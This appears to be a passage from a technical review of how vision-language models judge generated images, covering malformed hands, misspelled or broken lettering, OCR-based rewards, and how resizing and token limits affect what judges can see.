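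People flagged every defective image under the same instruction, so its wording isn't too strict for them. For a developer, the result is the same whether the model didn't perceive the defect or perceived it and didn't flag it, because the defective image passes. But low recall on this question doesn't prove that the model failed to perceive the defect, and a different instruction might recover some of the misses.

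Some developers write much harsher instructions. One in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) tells the judge to act as an extremely strict inspector, to "Count fingers on EVERY visible hand" and to fail the image for any clearly visible structural defect. An image with an extra finger should get 4 or 5 points out of 10. A separate judge checks whether the image matches the prompt, so a good match can't make up for a malformed hand. Burgess, Abdal and colleagues argue in *ArtifactLens* (2026) that existing models can detect such defects if developers give them better support. But a harsher instruction may make a judge behave more like Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding more defects and rejecting more sound images. Zhang and colleagues used the same wording throughout, so their results don't show how large that trade-off would be for GPT-5.4.

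Li, Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about anatomy in 82% of cases. Like the agreement rates that Hayes and colleagues reported, this figure depends on how many images fail. If people rejected the SDXL images as often as the judge did, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with people 87% of the time.

### Defects that people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues chose images with one clear defect, but many real defects are less clear. SQUARE-Bench, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is a harder and broader test that covers nearly 10,000 images from 22 generators and more than 3,000 photographs. They tested 23 models, which answered questions about an image without seeing its prompt. Five human experts who had no part in building the benchmark answered the same questions.

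The table shows the accuracy on questions about flaws introduced by the generator, such as malformed structures.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.6% |
| Human expert, best overall | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4% |
| Human expert, worst overall | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.0% |
| Random guessing | 28.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as individual experts on these questions, and some open models did better. There were only about 180 questions, though, so differences of a few points mean little. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best expert by about eight points over the whole benchmark, which also covers scene content, realism and harmful material.

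This is consistent with the results on obvious defects. The correct answers in SQUARE-Bench come from a primary annotator and at least three reviewers, who revised any question they disagreed on. A single expert matched the agreed answer only about two-thirds of the time, so people don't reliably see many of these flaws. A judge that misses them doesn't have a blind spot in the sense used here. On the obvious defects, most judges fall short of people's nearly perfect accuracy.

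The question format probably matters too. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 62.6% of the SQUARE-Bench questions about generator flaws correctly, but flagged only 0.4% of Zhang and colleagues' defective images when it answered immediately. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the images differ, but models seem to identify more flaws when a question offers specific possibilities than when it asks them to report any defect.

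Zhao and colleagues also recorded what each prompt was meant to produce, which may help explain the errors. On average, models were about 10 points less accurate when the image differed from the intention. When they got these questions wrong, they chose the intended answer about 89% of the time, as if they saw the normal hand that should have been there. The 89% is partly due to the question format, since about two-thirds of the questions are yes/no or real/generated, where the only wrong answer is usually the intended one. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that images that differ from the intention may just be harder to read.

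### A specialist for hands

Hands have a complicated structure but take up little of the image, and people quickly notice errors in them. After an earthquake in Tibet, a widely shared picture showed a boy trapped under rubble. His hand appeared to have six fingers, which was key evidence that the picture was generated. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *HandEval*, where they train a judge to score only hands.

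Their training data needed no human ratings. They took 40,000 photographs of real hands from two public collections, one of gestures and one of hand poses, and redrew the hands badly by running HandRefiner, a program for repairing malformed hands, in reverse. HandRefiner has a setting for how closely the new hand must follow the original pose. A low value of 0.4 produced badly distorted hands with realistic skin, and a high value of 0.7 produced accurate shapes with poor texture. Cropping the images around the hands and discarding small ones left 24,066 pairs. About a third show a hand holding or touching an object.

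HandEval is a vision-language model that also receives the positions of the joints. Training taught it to answer "good" for the real hand and "bad" for the redrawn one. Its score is the yes/no formula with these two words, stretched to a scale from 1 to 5:

4 × p(good) / (p(good) + p(bad)) + 1.

If "good" is three times as likely as "bad", the score is 4.

In this training data, all the good hands are photographs and all the bad ones contain synthetic pixels, so the model might learn to recognise redrawn skin instead of wrong anatomy. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on 100 images, all synthetic, from ten generators including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. Eight experts rated the structure and texture of the hands, and the team removed outlying ratings before averaging.

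The next table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the experts. The last column compares the average scores of whole generators.

| Measure | Single images | Generator averages |
|---|---|---|
| HandEval | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Q-Align | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| HPSv2 | 0.06 | −0.37 |
| PickScore | 0.00 | −0.25 |

DeQA-Score and Q-Align, vision-language models that rate general image quality, follow hand quality fairly well. The gap between them and HandEval is uncertain because the test used only 100 images. The other three learned from people's choices between images, and two of them, HPSv2 and PickScore, carry practically no information about the hands. The negative values for generator averages are based on ten generators, so they may well be due to chance. Further training on the hand pairs helped these measures only a little,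 with PickScore rising from 0.00 to 0.17.

A score for an entire picture reflects much more than the hand, so a measure with a low correlation may still be useful in general, but a developer can't rely on it to detect bad hands. Li, Shi and colleagues' results support this. Training FLUX.1 on preferences about single body parts reduced its anatomical error rate from 42% to 29%, while its average score on a later version of HPSv2 only went from 0.303 to 0.304.

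HandEval's comparison includes no GPT, Gemini or Claude models, so it doesn't show whether a specialist judge is better than a strong general judge with a good instruction. Removing the joint positions lowered HandEval's correlation only from 0.66 to 0.61, so most of its advantage over the preference scores must come from elsewhere, probably from training on hands alone.

Wang and colleagues also used HandEval to improve a generator. They started from Concept Slider, a method that fine-tunes a generator to move towards one description ("realistic hand") and away from its opposite ("poorly drawn hand"). During training, they cropped the hands from the generated images, scored them with HandEval, and added a penalty that grows with the square of the score's distance from a perfect 5.

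Each of three versions of SDXL generated 40 images. The average HandEval score was 2.31 for the original, 2.73 with Concept Slider and 3.66 with the added HandEval penalty. These scores are weak evidence because the last version was trained to raise them. Human votes are better evidence. Participants asked which version had the best hands chose the original 19.2% of the time, Concept Slider 23.9%, and the version with the HandEval penalty 56.9%. They voted only on the hands, so the result doesn't show whether the rest of the picture got better or worse.

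## Do judges notice misspelled and garbled text?

Text, like hands, often takes up little of an image, but people quickly notice when something is wrong with it. Suppose the prompt asks for a café with a sign that reads COFFEE. One generator makes a spelling error, painting COFEE in clean, regular letters. Another paints all six letters but malforms the first F by leaving off a bar.

A measure of one of these defects may not detect the other. In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) had people rate the appearance of generated text while ignoring its spelling as far as possible. By that standard, the clean COFEE deserves a higher score than the COFFEE with the broken F, whereas a spelling check may rank them the other way round. Generators can also improve in one respect and get worse in the other. On *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests images with long texts, the fast version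 of Z-Image scored 3.8 points higher than the standard version for text clarity, but 14.8 points lower for reproducing the requested words.

### The usual text-reading reward

To check spelling, developers usually run a text reader on the image. This can be a specialist program for optical character recognition (OCR) or a vision-language model. They then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the transcription into the requested text. This count is the edit distance, and the reward is

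1 − edit distance / length of the requested text.

COFEE lacks one of six letters, so its reward is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) gives the exact reward rule released with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for image generators. The rule ignores capitals and spaces, never lets the reward fall below 0, and gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in the transcription. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses nearly the same rule and averages it over all the texts the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for COFFEE, both rules give 1.0 to a sign that reads COFFEES and to a correct sign above three lines of gibberish. Perfect transcription wouldn't change these scores, because the rules ignore extra text.

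The average reward can also overstate how accurately the images render text. In the Flow-GRPO analysis, training raised the mean reward on 200 prompts from 0.54 to 0.92, but the reader transcribed the text exactly as requested in only 64% of images, up from 19%. The remaining 36% must therefore average about 0.78, or roughly three wrong characters in a text of fifteen.

A stricter formula can reduce this problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one for the generator Ideogram-4. A vision-language model transcribes the image without seeing the prompt, so it can't copy the expected answer. Half of the reward depends on an exact match, 30% on approximate similarity, and 20% on the share of expected words that appear anywhere in the transcription. If the image shows COFEE instead of COFFEE, the similarity is 0.83 but the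 reward is only 0.25.

### Readers that correct or skip

Even without the prompt, a model reading the text in an image has learned which words are common. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting failures: the model silently corrects flawed text to what it probably should have been, or it skips text that is too blurred or distorted to read.

If the reader corrects the text to COFFEE, both the sign that lacks a letter and the one with the broken F get an edit distance of 0 and a reward of 1.0. If the reader skips the broken F instead, the reward falls to 0.83, so the sign is penalised, but only by accident. Skipping an illegible line that the prompt never requested does not lower the reward, even under a formula that penalises additions.

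Text readers can read garbled strings as real words. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the text reader DeepSeek-OCR read an image of the string "ayreadl" as "already". It read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". According to *UltraText Bench*, *TypeScore* (2024), an early measure that used GPT-4o as its reader, reported that vision-language models can silently correct wrong characters. *GlyphPrinter* (2026) gives examples in which text readers return the same output for correct and incorrect letter shapes.

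### A penalty for broken letters

Zhu and colleagues' solution was to fine-tune two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, to mark malformed characters instead of guessing what they are. They used about 1.4 million training samples. Some were generated images in which annotators had marked the malformed characters. Others were synthetic, and many of these contained Chinese characters in which a program had deleted, inserted or swapped strokes.

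For the sign with the broken F, this reader should return CO#FEE, with # as the marker. The reward then combines two scores. The structure score is

1 − 5 × malformed characters / all characters in the image's text,

with a minimum of 0. The factor of 5 makes rare errors count. For COFFEE with one broken letter, the score is 1 − 5 × 1/6 = 0.17. The second score, for semantic alignment, compares the words in the image with the requested words. It pairs them up so that the total edit distance is as small as possible, and it subtracts for every word left without a partner. If the marked letter counts as one mismatch, this score is 0.83. The reward is the average of the two, (0.17 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.5.

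The table compares the rewards, assuming that TextPecker's reader marks the letter correctly.

| Sign | Ordinary reward, reader makes no correction | Ordinary reward, reader corrects | TextPecker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE, all letters sound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COFEE, all letters sound | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| COFFEE, one letter broken | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

TextPecker's formula penalizes a broken letter much more than a missing one. This makes sense if appearance matters most, but a developer who generates price lists would probably want the opposite. The penalty also depends heavily on the length of the text. One broken letter in 100 characters only lowers the structure score to 0.95, but the score falls to 0 if a fifth of the characters are broken.

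### How well do models spot malformed letters?

Zhu and colleagues instructed general vision-language models, like their own reader, to transcribe the text and mark malformed characters. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The last column gives the share of well-formed English text that each model read correctly.

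| Model | F1, English | F1, Chinese | Sound English text read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 (text reader) | 0 | 0.024 | 72.0% |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 (text reader) | 0 | 0.008 | 61.0% |
| MonkeyOCR (text reader) | 0 | 0.025 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 | 80.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 | 75.9% |
| TextPecker, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 | 91.8% |
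| TextPecker, from InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 | 94.4% |

The zeros for the specialist readers aren't surprising, since they are designed to transcribe characters, not to flag malformed ones. The low scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative, though the scoring rule was strict. An answer counted only if the number of flagged characters was between 0.7 and 1.43 times the true number. A model that flagged only four of ten malformed letters got no credit, so a model with a low F1 may still have detected some errors.

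Before its extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B read well-formed text better than the other models without that training, but it was among the worst at flagging malformed letters. Ordinary reading training teaches a model to recover words from damaged text, which helps it read a faded photograph but makes it worse at judging an image generator.

The trained versions had an advantage because the test images came from the same kind of source as their training data. On English images without synthetic samples, the InternVL3 version still reached 0.850. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator outside the training data, TextPecker scored 0.752 under normal conditions, while the untrained InternVL3 scored 0.

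GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 judges, including newer models, but grouped garbled text with violations of physics and identity, so their results don't show how well the newer models did on text alone.

*TextAlign* (2026) gets its reward from a vision-language model, which looks for defects in the text as a whole, in words and in single letters in three separate calls. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a model without special training would miss many of the single-letter defects.

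### Comparison with human ratings

Koltsov and colleagues compared judges' scores with people's ratings instead of marked errors. They collected more than 500,000 ratings of 10,000 cropped pieces of generated text, and had people rate the text in 1,500 whole images from ten recent generators. They told the vision-language judges to score only the appearance of the text and to ignore its meaning and spelling. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

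| Measure | Cropped text | Whole images |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQA, a small model trained on such ratings | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Confidence of the text reader PaddleOCR | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Qwen3-VL-235B judged cropped text almost as well as the specialist model, but its correlation fell by more than half on whole images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ANTIQA and PaddleOCR score only the text regions a detector has found, while the vision-language models had to judge the whole image. Small letters also lose detail when the image is resized. But benchmarks and training runs normally give the judge the whole image, so the whole-image correlation is the relevant one for most uses.

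The difference affects which images get selected. When each measure was used to pick the best of five images for the same prompt, random choice gave an average text rating of 2.57 out of 5, and a perfect choice would have given 3.07. Choosing by the confidence of PaddleOCR, a simple text reader, gave 2.91. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 2.68 with whole images and 2.81 with separate crops.

An OCR model's confidence, however, is a poor measure of spelling. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, Hong and Zhou (2026) asked generators to reproduce passages of 64 to 512 words. PaddleOCR's average confidence was 0.963 for GPT-Image-1.5 at medium quality and 0.941 for Flux.2. Flux.2's letters were mostly legible but often weren't the requested ones. It made 1.35 errors per requested character, partly because it added text that nobody had asked for, while GPT-Image-1.5 made 0.09.

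A script that reads the text in an image and measures its edit distance from the intended text is still a reasonable choice for checking spelling. In *VISTAR* (2025), a script of this kind agreed with people's choices between two images 82.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a vision-language judge. The test used more than 15,000 pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though newer judges may have narrowed it.

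### Does a blind reward still improve letters?

Zhu and colleagues trained several generators with the ordinary text-reading reward and with their own reward. The table shows the results for FLUX.1 on 314 English prompts. Structural quality is the structure score without the factor of 5, so 0.672 means about a third of the characters were malformed.

| Reward used in training | Structural quality | Semantic alignment |
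|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| Ordinary text reader, edit distance | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| Ordinary text reader, words matched in pairs | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker's reader, words matched in pairs | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| TextPecker's reader, with structure score added | 0.988 | 0.719 |

The ordinary reward reduced malformed characters from about 33% to 2.4%, although its reader can't recognise a character as malformed. The reduction probably happened because a reader can correct only mild damage. It misreads or skips a badly broken letter, which lowers the generator's reward, so the generator learns to draw letters that are easy to read, and these usually have the right shape. TextPecker's reward halved the remaining malformed characters to 1.2% and improved the wording more clearly.

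The version of TextPecker that supplied the reward also did the scoring. This favours the generator trained on it, because any systematic error in TextPecker affects both the training and the evaluation. The benchmarks' original scores, which don't depend on TextPecker, provide a partial check. On OneIG-Bench, the score rose from 0.567 to 0.754 with the ordinary reward and to 0.845 with TextPecker's. On CVTG-2K, the scores with the two rewards were nearly equal, at 0.778 and 0.777. These scores support the gain in spelling, but they can't confirm the improvement in letter shape because they come from ordinary readers.

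Training with TextPecker's reward doesn't always lead to higher scores, even when TextPecker does the scoring. On the longer texts of LongText-Bench, FLUX.1 scored 0.707 for semantic alignment after training with the ordinary reward and 0.672 after training with TextPecker's.

The ordinary reward may also help less when a generator already draws most letters well. *TextVerifier* (2026) trained Qwen-Image, a strong generator of Chinese text, with a reward that only checked what a reader recognised. The share of correctly drawn characters rose only from 0.812 to 0.822. Adding a term for character shape raised it to 0.915. This fits the explanation above, because a strong generator's errors are more often mild enough for a reader to correct.

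But Zhu and colleagues found a larger benefit from the ordinary reward on the same generator. For Chinese prompts from OneIG-Bench, it raised structural quality from 0.894 to 0.945, while TextPecker's reward raised it to 0.956. As in TextPecker's case, the TextVerifier figures come from the model that supplied the reward. The two scorers give different estimates of how much a blind reward helps Qwen-Image, and people would have to rate the characters to show which is closer.

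### Chinese characters and other scripts

Chinese makes the problem harder because readers see each character as one unit, but it is made up of smaller components. A character with one wrong component and a complete scribble may both count as one edit, so the score doesn't reward a generator for getting closer to the right shape. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) replaces this all-or-nothing score with a recogniser that breaks a character into its components and counts how many have to change. It reports better results than TextPecker on two of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used.

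General models also silently correct Chinese characters. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on handwritten characters that don't exist. Most models often failed to distinguish them from the nearest real character, and the most common error was to write down the real one. The images were handwriting, not generated signs, but a judge that made the same error would pass a generator's invented characters.

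Some evidence from other languages is more encouraging. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) compared a judge with people on 240 edited images in 12 languages. Their agreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, where 1 is perfect. The judge also saw the original image and a correct reference image, so its task was easier than judging a new image from the prompt alone. With only 20 images per language, differences between the languages mean little.

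### Long texts

A menu or newspaper page may contain thousands of characters, and a single wrong price makes the image unusable. *UltraText Bench* tests generators with 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, that each ask for 4 to 12 separate pieces of text. The hardest English prompts average about 2,400 characters. The judge, a vision-language model called Q-Judger, receives the image and the complete requested text. It returns six scores from 0 to 100 but no transcription, so nobody can check which parts of the image it read.

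The published examples include scores that were too high and too low. Q-Judger gave maximum scores to an image of computer code in which some small characters were degraded. It also gave zero for accuracy and completeness to an image of a chat in which some of the requested text was visible. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such errors are. Ten people helped evaluate the scores, but the benchmark doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

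This uncertainty matters most for the best generators. GPT Image 2 averaged 99.35 at its low quality setting, and 83.6% of its images received 100 on all six scores. The model may have nearly solved the task, or the judge may be missing its remaining errors.

### When sound text looks wrong

A judge can also flag text that has nothing wrong with it. Under Zhu and colleagues' instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly read only 41.5% of the well-formed English text (last column of the perception table), so a reward based on its transcriptions would often penalize a generator for well-formed text.

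A model's size can affect whether it tends to miss errors or invent them. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025), the smallest QwenVL model detected 73% of the images with spelling errors, but it tended to treat text as wrong and could "correct" text that was fine. The 32-billion-parameter version tended to treat text as correct. About 97% of its flags were right, but it missed more of the errors. Out of 50 faulty images, people completely corrected 41, while GPT-4o, the best model, completely corrected 16.

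Unusual lettering also causes false alarms. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) presented questions to models as images and found that font alone changed their accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with a handwriting font causing the largest drop. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up, recombined and overlaid Chinese characters and English words. People could still read the results, but models often returned unrelated or incoherent text. A judge with the same weakness would fail a legible shop sign in decorative lettering.

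Training on malformed letters doesn't remove this problem. On extremely stylised text from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, TextPecker's F1 was 0.571, down from 0.752 on normal text. It read 57.7% of the well-formed characters correctly, slightly less than the 58.8% for InternVL3 without that training. One reason may be that creating TextPecker's synthetic errors requires data on each character's strokes, which exists for standard fonts but not for most artistic ones.

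The right verdict on decorative text can also be unclear, as with the meaningless letters on the nautical chart that Yu and colleagues discuss. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with artistic lettering, where designers deliberately join strokes, add symbols or turn parts of a letter into pictures. In a logo, for example, a missing bar on the F of COFFEE may be part of the design, though it would be a defect in a plain font.

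## How much detail survives resizing and tokenisation?

Many of the defects that judges miss are small, such as a sixth finger or a letter without its bar, possibly because the detail never reaches the language model. The software that prepares the image may shrink it, which permanently destroys detail. The vision encoder then turns the remaining pixels into a limited number of visual tokens. This step doesn't necessarily destroy detail, but it may leave only a few vectors to describe a hand.

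### A hand measured in tokens

Suppose the picture of the woman with the cup is 1,024 pixels square, her hand is 90 pixels wide, and each finger is 15 pixels wide. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token stands for four patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens as a formula:

tokens = height × width / (14 × 14 × 4).

At one token per 28 × 28 pixels, a 1,024 × 1,024 image comes to about 1,340 tokens. The actual number differs slightly because Qwen Team first resize both sides to multiples of 28. If 1,024 pixels become 1,036, the grid has 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens.

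Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a hand 90 pixels wide spans about 3.2 tokens. If the hand is about as tall as it is wide, it covers the area of roughly ten tokens. A finger is about half a token wide, so a single token often contains parts of two fingers.

Now suppose the software first shrinks the image to 512 pixels. The whole image then has about 330 tokens, and the hand covers fewer than three. The finger is 7.5 pixels wide, about a quarter of a token's width.

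The finger that is half a token wide in the larger image may still be visible to the model. A colour square of 28 by 28 pixels has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, and each token in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The vector is large enough to hold the whole square, but whether it preserves the finger's edges depends on what the encoder learned to keep. In the smaller image, resizing removes three quarters of the pixels before the encoder runs.

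The position of the hand matters too. The token grid rarely lines up with the hand, so the hand touches four or five columns of tokens, and the outer ones also contain background. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) compared how the small model Qwen2-VL-2B represented the same content at different positions on a blank background. The representations became more similar in the later layers of the encoder, but clear differences remained. A judge could therefore give different answers about the same hand in two places, although the paper didn't test hands.

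Newer models don't always have finer tokens. *VTCBench* reports that the patches in Qwen3-VL grew to 16 by 16 pixels, which makes each token 32 pixels wide. At that size, the same image has 1,024 tokens, and the hand covers about eight of them.

### Caps on pixels and tokens

The first Qwen-VL model used a fixed input size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains that in Qwen models since Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens increases in small steps with the size of the image. Large images therefore need more memory and computing time, and developers can set a maximum number of pixels, above which the software shrinks the image.

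These caps can be low. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) limited Qwen2-VL to between 256 and 426 tokens per image to save memory, depending on the number of images in the question. At 256 tokens, the picture of the woman shrinks to 448 pixels on each side and her hand covers about two tokens. That study isn't about judging generated images, but a developer who uses a Qwen model as a reward must also choose a cap. The same judge could have ten tokens for the hand in one training run and two in another, so a reward is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel cap.

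Companies that sell access to their models publish image limits. For GPT-6 Astra, a recent model that uses 32-pixel tokens, OpenAI offers three main image settings. "Low" shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 tokens, and "original", the default, almost always keeps the image's size. OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 tokens.

Claude models divide an image into tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens, while older ones accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic shrinks a larger image to the biggest size that fits both limits.

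Google sets a token count for each image instead of a pixel size. Its *Media resolution* guide lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with other settings of 280, 560 or 2,240. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes Gemini's input as a fixed grid, so a larger image doesn't get more tokens.

The table applies these rules to the picture of the woman at 1,024 pixels and to the same scene at 2,048 pixels, where the hand is 180 pixels wide.

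| Model and setting | Image tokens at 1,024 px | Hand tokens at 1,024 px | Image tokens at 2,048 px | Hand tokens at 2,048 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no cap | 1,369 | 10 | 5,329 | 41 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,369 | 10 | 4,761 | 37 |
| Older Claude models | 1,369 | 10 | 1,521 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 1,024 | 8 | 4,096 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,024 | 8 | 2,500 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 256 | 2 | 256 | 2 |
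| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 1,120 | 9 | 1,120 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, low | 280 | 2 | 280 | 2 |

At 1,024 pixels, the choice of company hardly matters as long as the developer avoids the low settings, but it matters a lot at 2,048 pixels. At that size, the newer Claude models have about four times as many tokens for the hand as Gemini at its default setting, and the older Claude models gain almost nothing from the larger image.

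The names of the settings can mislead. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows up to 6,144 tokens, while "high" allows only 2,500. GPT-4o, which *TypeScore* used to read generated text, shrinks the shorter side of an image to 768 pixels even at high detail, which reduces the woman's hand from 90 pixels to 68.

Price is another reason to send small images. Anthropic estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $5.18 per thousand images at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and $19.14 per thousand at 3,840 by 2,160. A training run that scores a million images would cost about $5,200 at the smaller size and $19,100 at the larger one, excluding the cost of text.

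### How many tokens does a small object need?

To test this directly, Shi and colleagues gave 12 models an example of a symbol and an image that contained several copies of it, and asked for the position of every copy. In one set of images, eight copies were mixed with eight similar-looking symbols on a canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They measured recall, the share of copies that the model found.

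Recall rose gradually with the width of the symbol in tokens. The width at which a model found half of the copies ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 tokens. Larger symbols also have more pixels, but Gemini 3.8 allows a cleaner test because the number of tokens can change while the pixels stay the same. For symbols 8 pixels wide, its recall was 44%, 54% and 71% at three increasing token budgets. On floor plans, moving from the low to the default budget raised F1 by 0.17 for images with symbols narrower than 1.5 tokens, and by only 0.05 for the others.

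The woman's hand is 3.2 tokens wide, well above the minimum of 1.5 that Shi and colleagues recommend, so a judge should have little trouble finding it. Her fingers are about half a token wide, in the range where some models found most of the symbols and others missed most of them. Locating a symbol differs from noticing bad anatomy, so the threshold for fingers may be higher or lower.

Each finger would have to be 42 pixels wide instead of 15 to span 1.5 tokens, so the whole image would have to be 2.8 times as wide and as tall. This would raise the number of tokens to about 10,500, more than twice the limit of the newest Claude models. Cropping the image around the hand would avoid most of this increase.

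Tokens per object only partly explain recall. Shi and colleagues also found that it falls when a request contains more material to search, even if the symbols stay the same size. When they put eight sections of a technical drawing into one request, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47, though the model typically had only four symbols to report.

A judge that inspects a crowded picture in one go may therefore miss a hand even when plenty of tokens represent it. This also makes it harder to interpret Koltsov and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-235B rated cropped text much better than text in whole images, because cropping makes the letters fill more of the image but also removes everything else the judge would have to inspect.

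### Text is the most sensitive to resolution

*VisualOverload* (2025) tested versions of InternVL3 on the same crowded images at sizes from 640 by 480 pixels to 4K. The models' ability to read text depended strongly on resolution. On the other tasks, accuracy improved only slightly and levelled off above 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

The levelling off may come from the model's own cap. By default, InternVL3 divides an image into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a small overview. The tiles hold about 2.4 million pixels in total, slightly more than an image of 1,920 by 1,080, so the model shrinks anything much larger. (*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* describes a single fixed size for InternVL3, perhaps because it ran the model without tiling.)

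*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about scanned pages. Accuracy collapsed when the longer side of each page had at most 512 pixels, and it levelled off near 2,048. Scans finer than 144 dots per inch didn't increase the token count, which stayed at about 7,550 for five pages and the question. This is roughly 1,500 tokens per page, just under Anthropic's limit of 1,568 for older models.

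In *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, OpenAI warns that small items such as phone numbers on a form tend to degrade first when an image shrinks, and recommends the "original" setting for fine text. This is vendor guidance, not an experiment, but it agrees with the measurements.

Large, clean text survives downscaling much better. *Reading, Not Thinking* rendered questions from school science exams as images of 1,280 by 720 pixels and varied their scale. Most models were about as accurate at half the width and height, but much less accurate below that. Qwen3-VL's formula gives 900 tokens for the full image and 225 for the half-size one, so three quarters of the tokens were unnecessary for this text. The same may be true of a shop sign that fills half the picture, but not of the small print on a menu.

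In *CIVET* (2025), models answered questions about simple drawn objects more accurately when the image size increased to 672 by 672 pixels, but not significantly more accurately when it increased again to 1,344 by 1,344. For objects from real photographs, the largest size gave the best results.

### When a larger image makes the judge worse

Enlarging a small image before sending it to the judge spreads a feature such as a hand over more tokens, which can make its details easier for the model to use. But enlarging can't restore detail that an earlier resize destroyed, because the new pixels are computed from the old ones.

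Schild and de Melo tested how enlarging images by factors of 1.5 to 6 affected models' answers to 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks. Several models improved at 1.5 and declined at larger factors, while others were already worse at 1.5. Once an image exceeds a model's token limit, the software shrinks it again.

They also placed images on a larger white canvas, which adds tokens without changing the picture. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by 10% at most and barely affected models that process images at their original size. Extending it in only one direction added fewer tokens but lowered accuracy more, by 5% to 18%. Schild and de Melo list diluted attention, where a model spreads its attention over too many tokens, as one of three main causes of failure. But this comparison suggests that an unusual image shape does more harm than the extra tokens.

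Strong recent models can also do worse when given more detail. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's F1 on large technical drawings was 0.89 when the drawings were 1,600 pixels on the longer side, but 0.33 in its high-resolution mode. The most detailed setting is therefore not always the best one, and developers can check this by comparing the judge's scores at two or three sizes on images with known defects.

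### Defects that are large enough to see

Some failures hardly depend on resolution. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count things in pictures that contradict common knowledge. Average accuracy across five models was 15.4% for images 384 pixels wide and 18.3% for images 1,152 pixels wide, which had nine times as many pixels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed at about 15%. The study concludes that memorised knowledge overrides what is in the picture. The small effect of resolution doesn't prove this, but it makes lack of detail an unlikely explanation. The models are more than a year old, so newer ones may count better.

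*Reading, Not Thinking* shows more directly that the tokens can contain information a model doesn't use. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems given as text, but only 30.7% when they were shown as images. When it first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its transcription, it reached 94.8%, so it could read the text. Given only the image, it tended to answer immediately, and its answers across the benchmarks averaged 32 characters instead of 618.

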